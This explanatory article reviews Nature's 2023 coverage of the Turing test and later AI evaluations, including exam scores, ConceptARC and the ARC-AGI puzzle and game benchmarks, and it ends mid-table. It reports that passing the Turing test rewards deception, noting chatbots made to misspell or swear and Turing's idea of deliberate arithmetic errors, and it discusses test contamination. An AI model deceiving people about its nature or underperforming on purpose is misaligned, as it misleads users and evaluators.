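# Nature's reporting on the Turing test and new ways to assess AI

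## What Nature reported in 2023 about the Turing test and benchmarks

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a way to assess machine intelligence. In the test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. It became the best-known standard for a thinking machine. By 2023, chatbots such as ChatGPT could hold conversations that many people could not tell from human ones. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their arrival reopened the argument about what the test measures and what researchers should use instead.

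The journal Nature covered that argument on 27 July 2023 in *ChatGPT broke the Turing test* (2023), a four-page feature by Celeste Biever, the journal's chief news and features editor. The online headline also mentioned a race for new ways to assess AI, while the print headline was "The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail". Those tests were puzzles made of coloured grids, called ConceptARC. GPT-4, then the most advanced model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, solved at most a third of the puzzles in any category.

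Nature publishes peer-reviewed research papers, Comment articles in which outside experts give their opinions, and news features in which reporters interview researchers and describe their work. "ChatGPT broke the Turing test" is the headline of a news feature and was not based on a peer-reviewed Nature paper. Seven of the nine works in Biever's reference list were preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and one of the seven was OpenAI's own report on GPT-4.

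### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before, so the machine's standard of comparison is a human being who is also pretending. This question was to replace "Can machines think?", which Turing thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". (Biever presents the two questions as equivalent in Turing's eyes, which is a little too strong.)

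Turing also made a forecast in the paper that later writers have often treated as a pass mark. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning, which means the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Turing called this a conjecture, and the paper does not make 30% the threshold for thinking.

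François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, told Biever that Turing had meant the test as a thought experiment, not something to be carried out literally. Turing's paper partly supports this. He considered the suggestion that someone simply try the game on existing computers, and answered that the question was whether "imaginable computers" would do well. But he also made a forecast that specified a percentage and a number of minutes, which invited people to run the test, and people have since run it.

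The longest-running attempt at a Turing test was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest founded in 1990 and paid for by the businessman Hugh Loebner. Judges held typed conversations with people and programs, and a program that could fool all four judges would win $100,000. Organisers gave out smaller awards every year but never the grand prize. Rob Wortham, of the UK society that had hosted the contests since 2014, said they stopped after 2019 because Loebner had died and the money had run out. Wortham thought LLMs would now stand a good chance of fooling the judges, and said it was a coincidence that the contests ended just before LLMs took off.

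### Did ChatGPT break it?

Biever's experimental evidence came from AI21 Labs, an AI company in Tel Aviv. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds to write each message, which could have no more than 100 characters, so a typical chat held four or five messages from each side. The bots ran on GPT-4 and on models from AI21 and Cohere. Each had a persona, such as Maria, a production worker from Rio de Janeiro who misspelled words, used slang, refused to answer factual questions and was bad at maths. The software gave some bots local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and let some of them leave the chat if a player was offensive.

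Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall. They were right 73% of the time about people and 60% of the time about bots. Biever reported the 60% figure, along with the AI21 researchers' remark that it was not much better than chance.

That remark overstates how well the bots did. By the same figures, players judged their partner to be human in 40% of games with bots and 73% of games with humans. The two rates would be equal if the bots were indistinguishable from people, so a gap of 33 points after a handful of very short messages suggests that players were picking up real differences. The overall 68% is just under Turing's 70%, but players had two minutes of conversation instead of five, and Jannai and colleagues said the comparison was not completely fair.

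Biever's text was more careful than the headline. Biever wrote that GPT-4 and similar models "would probably now pass the popular conception" of the test, at least in short conversations. Some readers complained online, with some justification, that this contradicted the word "broke" in the headline. Others objected that a bot's success might measure how readily people see a mind in a machine. ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned users' statements back into questions like a psychotherapist, had already impressed people despite having little or no intelligence.

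Within three months, Jones and Bergen (2023) reported a test that addressed both complaints. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, they cited Biever's feature as an example of public speculation and set out to check it. They thought the AI21 chats were too short for probing questions, and noted that players had to spend part of their time proving they were human and that the game had no simple program as a baseline. In their version, one player was always the interrogator, conversations ran for up to five minutes, and ELIZA served as the baseline. They analysed 4,730 games.

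Interrogators judged real people to be human 66% of the time. The best GPT-4 prompt scored 49.7% over 855 games, while one of AI21's own published prompts, also running on GPT-4, scored 21%, though over only 43 games. GPT-3.5, the model behind the standard ChatGPT of the time, scored 20% with its best prompt, slightly below the 22% for ELIZA, a program more than fifty years older.

Whether this counts as a pass depends on the standard. The best GPT-4 prompt exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast and matched chance, but it fell well short of the human rate, and Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous. "Broke" could also mean that the test was no longer informative. ELIZA's score is good evidence for that, but it would mean that ELIZA broke the test rather than ChatGPT. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and the feature's most prominent sceptic, gave two answers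 that show how loose the term had become. She told Eisenstein, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, a Nature Outlook article from later in 2023, that "really dumb chatbots" had met Turing's criterion decades ago. In 2024, in *Beyond Turing* in Communications of the ACM, she said that LLMs had not passed the test. These statements can both be true if the first is about the casual version of the test and the second is about a rigorous one.

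The online headline was premature in July 2023, though later evidence gave it more support. In a later three-party test, interrogators took the newer GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

Chollet raised a different objection, telling Biever that he could still easily detect an LLM by giving it a variation on a scenario that appeared many times in its training data. The model would often answer the familiar version and miss the change. Nobody tested this for the feature, but the claim was plausible for the models of the day, and results from both experiments weakly support it. AI21's players were somewhat better at spotting bots, at 65%, when they made requests that chatbots usually refuse, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators were more accurate if they knew something about LLMs. Chollet's claim doesn't contradict Turing's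 forecast, which was about an average interrogator and not an expert on the machine's weaknesses.

Chollet's more lasting criticism was that the test rewards deception, so developers who aim to pass it teach a program tricks instead of anything useful. Results from the AI21 game support him. Bots that used vulgar language were among the hardest to catch, with players identifying them only 52% of the time, and some players thought nonsensical replies came from a human pretending to be a bot. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4 generally did better when its instructions called for more spelling mistakes, and interrogators explained their verdicts mostly by style and personality, seldom by knowledge or reasoning. Turing anticipated the need for such mistakes when he wrote that a machine would have to make deliberate errors in arithmetic, because its accuracy would give it away. Jones and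 Bergen accept that the test is a poor measure of intelligence but think it is worth running because a machine's ability to pass for a person matters in itself, including for fraud and misinformation.

### Exams designed for people

Researchers had mostly stopped relying on the Turing test long before ChatGPT. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and by 2023 they were also giving models exams written for people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released with the model in March, covered around 30 of these exams. The table lists some of them, with percentiles among human test-takers in brackets.

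| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for US lawyers) | 298/400 (about 90th) | 213/400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 169/170 (about 99th) | 154/170 (about 63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4/6 (about 54th) | 4/6 (about 54th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87/150 (99th–100th) | 43/150 (31st–33rd) |
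| AP English Literature (high school) | 2/5 (8th–22nd) | 2/5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30/150 (6th–12th) | 36/150 (10th–19th) |
| AMC 12 (the same, for older pupils) | 60/150 (45th–66th) | 30/150 (4th–8th) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

These are results from early 2023 and say nothing about later models. Biever mentioned the bar exam and left out the failures, which are at least as informative. GPT-4 ranked near the top in biology and near the bottom in literature. It also scored twice as many points on the mathematics contest for older pupils as on the one for younger pupils, which would be a very odd result for a child. (OpenAI warned that its percentiles for these two contests were uncertain.)

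The bar exam figure was already in dispute when the feature appeared. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2023), which went online in May, argued that OpenAI's percentile was too high. GPT-4 came close to the 90th percentile only when compared with people who sat the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed the previous July and were retaking it. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 ranked in the 69th percentile, as Tech Brew (2024) reported when the paper reached a journal. The researchers who had first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute is only about rank, and GPT-4's score was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

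A more general worry was contamination, where the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. A model that has met a question before may in effect be looking up the answer. OpenAI checked for this by removing spaces and symbols from each question, choosing three random 50-character strings from it and searching the training data for them. It treated a question as contaminated if any string matched. It then scored each exam with and without the contaminated questions and reported the lower result. It found matches for none of the bar exam, 39% of the LSAT and all of the GRE writing tasks. Removing the contaminated questions made little difference to the scores.

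Some researchers doubted that this check was strict enough. A search for identical strings will miss a question that someone has reworded or translated. Outsiders could not run a better search, because OpenAI did not disclose what was in the training data. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench, a collection of around 200 tests for AI, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left that benchmark out of its results.

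Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University who also worked for the AI company Anthropic, told Biever that contamination was a complication but did not change the overall picture much. The exam table gives him some support. GPT-4 had seen all the GRE writing tasks and still produced middling essays, whereas its bar exam score came from questions with no detectable overlap with its training data. Memorised text alone does not explain that pattern. But Bowman had also seen benchmarks lose their value quickly. He had helped to build GLUE and then the harder SuperGLUE, two sets of language tests, and he told Eisenstein that models reached human level on such tests "basically as fast as we came up with them".

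Mitchell complained that success on exams could be brittle. She took a question from a business-school exam that ChatGPT had passed and rephrased it slightly. A person who could answer the original would have had no trouble with the new version, but ChatGPT got it wrong. Biever does not say which exam it was. The best-known case at the time was an operations management course at the Wharton School, whose professor, Christian Terwiesch, gave ChatGPT an A+ for one answer, as Knowledge at Wharton reported. One reworded question is weak evidence, and it cannot show how often such failures happen. Finding out would require testing many questions, each in several versions.

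When a person does well on the bar exam, an employer can infer abilities that the exam didn't test, such as following an unfamiliar argument or spotting an absurd instruction. This works because the tested and untested abilities tend to go together in people. Nobody had shown that they go together in LLMs, which learn very differently and can exploit regularities in language that no person would notice. Mitchell concluded that "extrapolating in the way that we extrapolate for humans" will not always work.

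Nick Ryder, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with her on this point. He told Biever that nobody should derive "any amount of equivalence" from comparing a person's result with a model's, and that the scores described only performance on the task. His position is sensible but hard to reconcile with how OpenAI presented the scores. The abstract of its report uses the phrase "human-level performance", and the exam results come with percentiles among human candidates.

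### "Sparks" and the two camps

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research posted a preprint called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which concluded that one could reasonably see GPT-4 as an early and incomplete artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, though the term has no agreed technical definition. The team tested an early version of GPT-4 on dozens of tasks, from writing mathematical proofs in the style of Shakespeare to finding a way around a map from written instructions. GPT-4 also passed psychologists' tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

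Eisenstein describes the experiment that most impressed Bubeck, which Biever does not mention. Bubeck's team asked GPT-4 to write code that would draw a unicorn. They heavily altered the code, deleted the horn, and asked the model to put it back. GPT-4 succeeded, which required finding the code that drew the head and placing a horn there at a suitable angle. Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence" of reasoning. The team also recorded clear failures, including a Sudoku puzzle that GPT-4 could not solve.

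Mitchell thought the work was unsystematic, "more like anthropology" than measurement. She also told Eisenstein that nobody could reproduce it because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. Better experiments on an open model would meet her objection. Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard University, wanted stronger evidence that a machine has theory of mind. He would need to see signs of an underlying process like the human one, so no score on a question-and-answer test would be enough.

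Ullman told Biever that the field is split into two camps. One sees glimmers of reasoning or understanding in what LLMs do, while the other, in which he placed himself and Mitchell, is much more cautious. He attributed the split to a lack of conclusive evidence and said there was no Geiger counter that could detect intelligence.

The camps differed less over the facts than over what should count as evidence. Bubeck told Biever that GPT-4 "certainly does not think like a person", and Bowman, who believed that LLMs had a basic capacity to reason, called that capacity "spotty". Bubeck considered the repaired unicorn enough. Bowman also looked inside the models, and told Eisenstein about work in which an LLM that reads a story builds an internal map of the places in it, which is closer to the kind of evidence Ullman wanted. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, cared about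 consistency. She was not sure she could call it understanding if a system was right 80% of the time and did something bizarre the other 20%. More data of the kind available in 2023 would not have settled this disagreement, but it could show where the models failed. Researchers on both sides told Biever that puzzles people find easy and machines find hard were a step in the right direction.

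## The ConceptARC puzzles and what GPT-4's failure showed

Chollet built the first set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), before chatbots were widely used. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a high score on a known task is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce the skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Mitchell later made a similar argument about exams. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. He told Biever that ARC was meant to test the ability "to adapt to things you have not seen before".

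### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC puzzle starts with a few demonstrations, usually two to four. Each is a pair of coloured grids, an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input grid. The answer counts only if the size of the output grid and every cell in it are right. The puzzles need no language, and Chollet tried to limit the knowledge they require to things people understand from a very early age, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

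Here is a small illustration about sameness, which does not come from any of the real test sets.

```
Demonstration 1
🟦⬛⬛⬛🟥⬛  →  🟦⬛⬛⬛🟥⬛
🟦🟦⬛⬛🟥🟥  →  🟦🟦⬛⬛🟥🟥
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛  →  ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟩🟩🟩⬛⬛  →  ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛

Demonstration 2
🟨🟨⬛⬛⬛🟥  →  ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛🟥
🟨🟨⬛⬛⬛🟥  →  ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛🟥
⬛⬛⬛🟩⬛⬛  →  ⬛⬛⬛🟩⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛🟩⬛⬛  →  ⬛⬛⬛🟩⬛⬛

Test input
🟦🟦⬛⬛🟧⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛🟧🟧
⬛🟩🟩⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
```

After the first demonstration, the rule could be to delete the green object or to delete the lowest one. The second demonstration rules out both, because the lowest object there is green and it stays. A rule that fits both demonstrations is to keep the two objects with the same shape and delete the other one. In the test grid, the orange object should disappear and the blue and green bars should stay.

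The version of GPT-4 that the public could use in early 2023 accepted only text, so Mitchell's team gave it a number for each cell: 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow, 7 for orange and so on. GPT-4 would have received the first input grid above like this:

```
[1 0 0 0 2 0]
[1 1 0 0 2 2]
[0 0 0 0 0 0]
[0 3 3 3 0 0]
```

The blue object is obvious in the picture, but in the text five other numbers separate its top cell from the cell directly below it.

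Chollet made 1,000 ARC tasks and kept 200 of them hidden. In a 2020 contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, programs tried 100 of the hidden tasks, with three guesses at each test grid. The winning program solved 21%. It searched through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations until it found one that turned the demonstration inputs into their outputs (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*). The program's author did not think it brought AGI any closer.

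Biever put the human score at 80%, a figure from a study in which 95 people each tried ten tasks drawn from 40 of the public ones. It is therefore not directly comparable with the 21%, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### What Mitchell's team changed

Mitchell's team saw two problems with ARC. Many of its tasks were hard even for people, so a machine could make real progress without scoring any better. And a solver that got one task right might have found a trick that worked only on that task. For ConceptARC, the team made easier tasks by hand and grouped them by concept. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task, for a total of 480 test grids.

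The tasks within a group differ a lot. In one sameness task, the solver keeps the objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that point the same way. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half otherwise. A trick that works on one is unlikely to work on the others.

The team recruited 482 people online and excluded 67, mostly for blank or nonsensical explanations of their answers. The remaining 415 each worked on about 17 tasks, including some very easy ones that served as practice and attention checks. GPT-4 and the two best Kaggle programs did the same puzzles, and every solver had three guesses at each test grid. The table shows the percentage of test grids solved for some of the concepts.

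| Concept | People | Kaggle winner | Kaggle runner-up | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 94 | 50 | 20 | 33 |
| Same and different | 88 | 53 | 17 | 17 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 47 | 7 |
| Extract objects | 86 | 43 | 43 | 3 |
| All 16 concepts | 91 | 52 | 28 | 19 |

GPT-4 scored below 30% on every concept except "center". On average, the specialised programs scored higher than GPT-4 but lower than people, though GPT-4 matched the winner on two concepts and beat the runner-up on several.

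People also made more sensible mistakes. In one copying task, a participant put the copy in the right place but deleted the original, which suggests they understood the idea but made a mistake in carrying it out. The machines' wrong answers were harder to interpret. Moskvichev and colleagues concluded that the machines' low scores indicated a failure to form the abstractions ARC is meant to test.

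### Was the test fair to GPT-4?

Bowman rejected that conclusion. He told Biever that ConceptARC was skewed against GPT-4, partly because it is a visual test. Even if such models were very good at this kind of reasoning, he said, "I don't think you'd really expect this experiment to have worked". *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) made a similar objection to ARC, pointing out that even a five-year-old has a "500-million-year evolutionary head start in visual processing".

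Mitchell agreed that comparing a language-only system with people, who have a highly developed visual system, might not be totally fair. But OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 that could read images, and she didn't think it would do much better. Sam Acquaviva, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he would be "shocked" if it did.

Acquaviva pointed to 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles confined to a single row, so that each object's cells stay next to each other in the text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe it in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. They first tested GPT-4 on 50 of the easiest ARC tasks, all of which a simple search program had already solved. GPT-4 solved 13 and gave correct reasoning for only three of those. They then rotated some puzzles by 90 degrees, which doesn't change the rule. GPT-4 did much worse when the objects were vertical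 and the text therefore split them across lines.

GPT-4 did better on the single-row puzzles but still made many mistakes, and Acquaviva did not think the gain was large enough to suggest that it reliably grasped the rules. That was a fair reading of the single-row result, but Biever's feature leaves out another experiment that supports Bowman's view. When Xu and colleagues used a separate program to find the objects and gave GPT-4 a list of them, its score on the 50 ARC tasks rose from 13 to 23, and it was nearly perfect on many types of 1D-ARC puzzle. The number format therefore explained a good part of the failure, but not all of it, because GPT-4 still failed on more than half of the easy ARC tasks.

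Bowman also offered positive evidence from an experiment by Kenneth Li at Harvard University and colleagues, who trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They didn't show it a board or tell it the rules, but it became very good at suggesting legal next moves. It could have done this from statistics about which moves tend to follow which, so the team tested whether it also represented the board. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and the probes were usually right. The team then altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour. The model's suggestions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using an internal representation of the board.

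The Othello result is stronger evidence about what happens inside a model than any puzzle score. It shows that learning to predict sequences can produce an internal model of the world behind them. But the Othello model had learned one game from a very large number of examples, while an ARC solver has to find a new rule from about three, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could build such an internal model while solving a puzzle.

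### Better prompts, and a version that could see

In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (November 2023), Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev retested GPT-4 because they thought the original prompt might have been too simple. The new prompt had detailed instructions and a solved example, and GPT-4 got up to three guesses at each puzzle. Its overall score rose to 33%. With the old prompt it had scored 19%, or 25% with a setting that makes answers more varied. On "top and bottom" puzzles in two dimensions, its score rose from 23% to at least 60%. The scores that Nature reported were therefore partly a result of the prompt, but even the better overall score was far below the 91% for people.

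The team tested GPT-4V, the image-reading version, on only the 48 simplest puzzles, which had served as attention checks for the human participants. People solved 95% of them. GPT-4 solved 65% to 69% from text, and GPT-4V solved 23% to 25% from pictures.

Mitchell's and Acquaviva's predictions were right, since the version that could process images did much worse. But the test did not isolate reasoning. GPT-4V could not reliably identify the colours in a grid and their positions, so it could fail a puzzle by misreading it, however well it reasoned. The scoring in all the tests so far also had a weakness, because Mitchell and colleagues marked only the output and ignored whether the model had described the right rule.

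### Right answers and intended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), also from Mitchell's group, scored the answer and the rule separately. It tested three reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. An early version of o3 had already done very well on ARC. Each model had one attempt at each of the 480 test grids and had to give both the output grid and a rule in words. The team varied whether the grids were given as numbers or images and whether the model could write and run Python code. For o3, the team also varied the reasoning effort, meaning how much the model could work through before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct grids.

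| Model | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3 | 67.9 | 6.7 | 18.1 |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

People scored 73% on the same measure, so o3 was slightly ahead of them in text. GPT-4o, a newer relative of GPT-4 without the reasoning training, got only 15%. The human score comes from the 2023 experiment and counts only first guesses, so about 18 points of the 91% came from second and third tries. Nature's 80% for people on the original ARC also looks high now. A later study, cited by Beger and colleagues, put people's average at 64% on ARC's public evaluation set.

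More effort helped o3 with text but not with images. Python helped it with images by letting it use image-processing software to find the grid. By 2025 text was clearly the easier format for the models, although Bowman's 2023 complaint had been based on the use of text.

The team then sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some unintended way, and those that were wrong. The illustration above allows an unintended rule. In both demonstrations, the object that disappears has the highest colour number, so "delete the highest number" fits them. It also gives the right answer for the test grid, where orange is 7. But the rule ignores shape, and it would fail if someone changed the colours.

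The models gave rules like this fairly often. One task required removing the top and bottom objects, and a participant described the rule that way. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but produced the wrong test grid. Another task required finding the bottom shape in a stack, and Claude's rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding box.

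With medium reasoning effort and Python, o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct text answers. The figure was similar for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the team could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. By these numbers, o3 gave both the right grid and the intended rule on 55% of the test grids, and people did so on between 54% and 68%. That difference is smaller than the one between 27% and 7%, and it could be close to zero.

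Accuracy alone overstated the models' ability to abstract in text but understated it with images. Given images, Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8%, and o3 and Claude showed the same pattern. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects in slightly wrong places.

The results on rules have three limitations. People saw the puzzles as pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would also take shortcuts if they had to work from numbers. "Intended" means intended by the puzzles' designers, so an unintended rule may still be valid. A model may not have used its stated rule to find the answer, although the rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

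Another test supports the idea that models rely on the number codes. Beger and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5.2 the public ARC evaluation tasks with each number replaced by a symbol such as "?" or "&", which does not change the underlying puzzles. Its score fell from 77–81% to 63–67%, probably because it had been trained on the standard format, but it kept most of its ability.

Later results supported Bowman's main point, that the basic capacity was there and future models would be better. Within two years, o3 was solving most of the puzzles, usually with the intended rule. GPT-4's failure in 2023 was real, but it was not evidence of a lasting limit on LLMs. Mitchell's claim that these systems lack "the same kind of abstract concepts" as people has held up better than her prediction about images. The models' rules were more often about cells, rows and numbers, while people's were more often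 about objects and shapes, so her claim is now about a difference in degree.

The puzzles had also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, which the team judged to be no harder than the originals. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly downloadable models they tested, scored 86.7% on the original puzzles and 63.5% on the new ones. Training on the originals probably explains part of the gap. The model got all ten test grids right for only 23% of the new tasks, but even a solver that got 90% of grids right, with its mistakes spread at random, would meet that standard for only about 35%. There is other evidence of inconsistency, though. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could reuse a rule, for example to classify new examples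 or to run it backwards, and found that a model could state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it consistently.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had read the demonstrations, which is closer to the evidence Ullman had asked for. They checked whether tasks that needed the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar activity. At the point in the network where this pattern was clearest, a task's activity was closer to that of a task with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation in 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Visual similarity between the grids explained only part of this. The activity grouped tasks less strongly by Mitchell's 16 concepts, at 64.5%. Unlike Li's team with Othello, they did not alter the activity to see whether the model's answers would change.

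## How AI caught up with the new tests, 2025 to 2026

Nature returned to Chollet's puzzles in January 2025 with a news report by Nicola Jones. A month earlier, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on the original test, by then renamed ARC-AGI-1, compared with the previous best AI score of 55.5%. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was an AGI. David Rein, who studies benchmarks at the evaluation group METR, cautioned that it was hard to tell whether the test measured an AI's ability to reason.

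MindsAI, a team in a 2024 contest with tight limits on computing power, scored 55.5%. o3 was tested under much looser limits, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. It gave o3 100 hidden puzzles at two computing settings. At the lower setting, o3 worked through each puzzle six times and scored 75.7%. At the higher setting, which used about 170 times as much computing, it worked through each puzzle 1,024 times, taking nearly 14 minutes per puzzle, and scored 87.5%.

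This version of o3 was not for sale, so estimates of its cost depend on which other OpenAI model's price is used. ARC Prize currently estimates $4,560 per puzzle at the expensive setting and about $26 at the cheaper one. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) puts the figures at $20,000 and $200. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The cost of AI fell quickly, as Chollet had expected. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle on a harder version of the test, though it solved little more than a third of the puzzles.

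OpenAI never released the version of o3 that scored 87.5%. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing power, and it scored 41% to 53% on the same test, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had trained the earlier version on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles.

Chollet attributed the jump to o3's ability to combine learned patterns in new ways by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, whereas earlier LLMs could only retrieve those patterns. This was partly speculation, because OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked. But reasoning training clearly made a large difference, since GPT-4o, which lacked it, scored only 5%.

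Good evidence also supported Rein's doubt. The best entry in the 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues report that all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search. About half the test may therefore have required no human-like abstraction. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers and no prior training, later solved 20% of a public set of the puzzles. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 was evidence that a system could solve new puzzles of this type, but it didn't show how the system solved them.

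### Chollet's predictions about ARC-AGI-2

Chollet predicted in the o3 report that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the test, even with a lot of computing power. He thought a smart person would still score over 95% without training.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but each puzzle typically combines several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In another, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to work through every step.

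Chollet was right about o3 by a wide margin. The released version scored 1.9% with low reasoning effort and 2.9% with medium. The preview version might have done better, given its results on ARC-AGI-1.

The claim about people is harder to check. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions, paying them a fee plus $5 for each correct task. Participants succeeded in 75% of attempts when the results are grouped by task, and solved 66% of the individual test grids they tried, so the average person was well below 95%. The 100% often given as the human score means that each task was solved by at least two people, after the team removed the tasks that failed this condition. A smart person might reach 95%, but these averages can't show whether one would, because each participant saw only a sample of the tasks.

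AI systems improved quickly. ARC Prize's annual review (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with software that made the model check and revise its answers, which increased the cost per task from 81 cents to about $30.

Some of this progress probably came from familiarity with the format. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 "green" and the number 6 "magenta" in its reasoning. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The hidden test puzzles could then resemble ones the model had practised, even if they had never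 leaked. ARC Prize could not tell how much this had helped, or whether the developers had done it on purpose.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things, notice what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

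The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, gives the formula. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the AI took:

```
level score = (h / a)²      with h / a capped at 1.15
game score  = (1×S1 + 2×S2 + 3×S3 + 4×S4 + 5×S5) / 15
```

S1 to S5 are the scores for a game's five levels, and an unsolved level scores zero. The foundation sets each level's baseline at the median number of actions used by the people who completed it, or the higher of the middle two counts if there is an even number of people. It originally used the second-best person's count, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave too much weight to luck.

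Here is an invented example, in which an AI solves three levels out of five.

| Level | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | not solved | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not solved | 0 | 5 | 0 |

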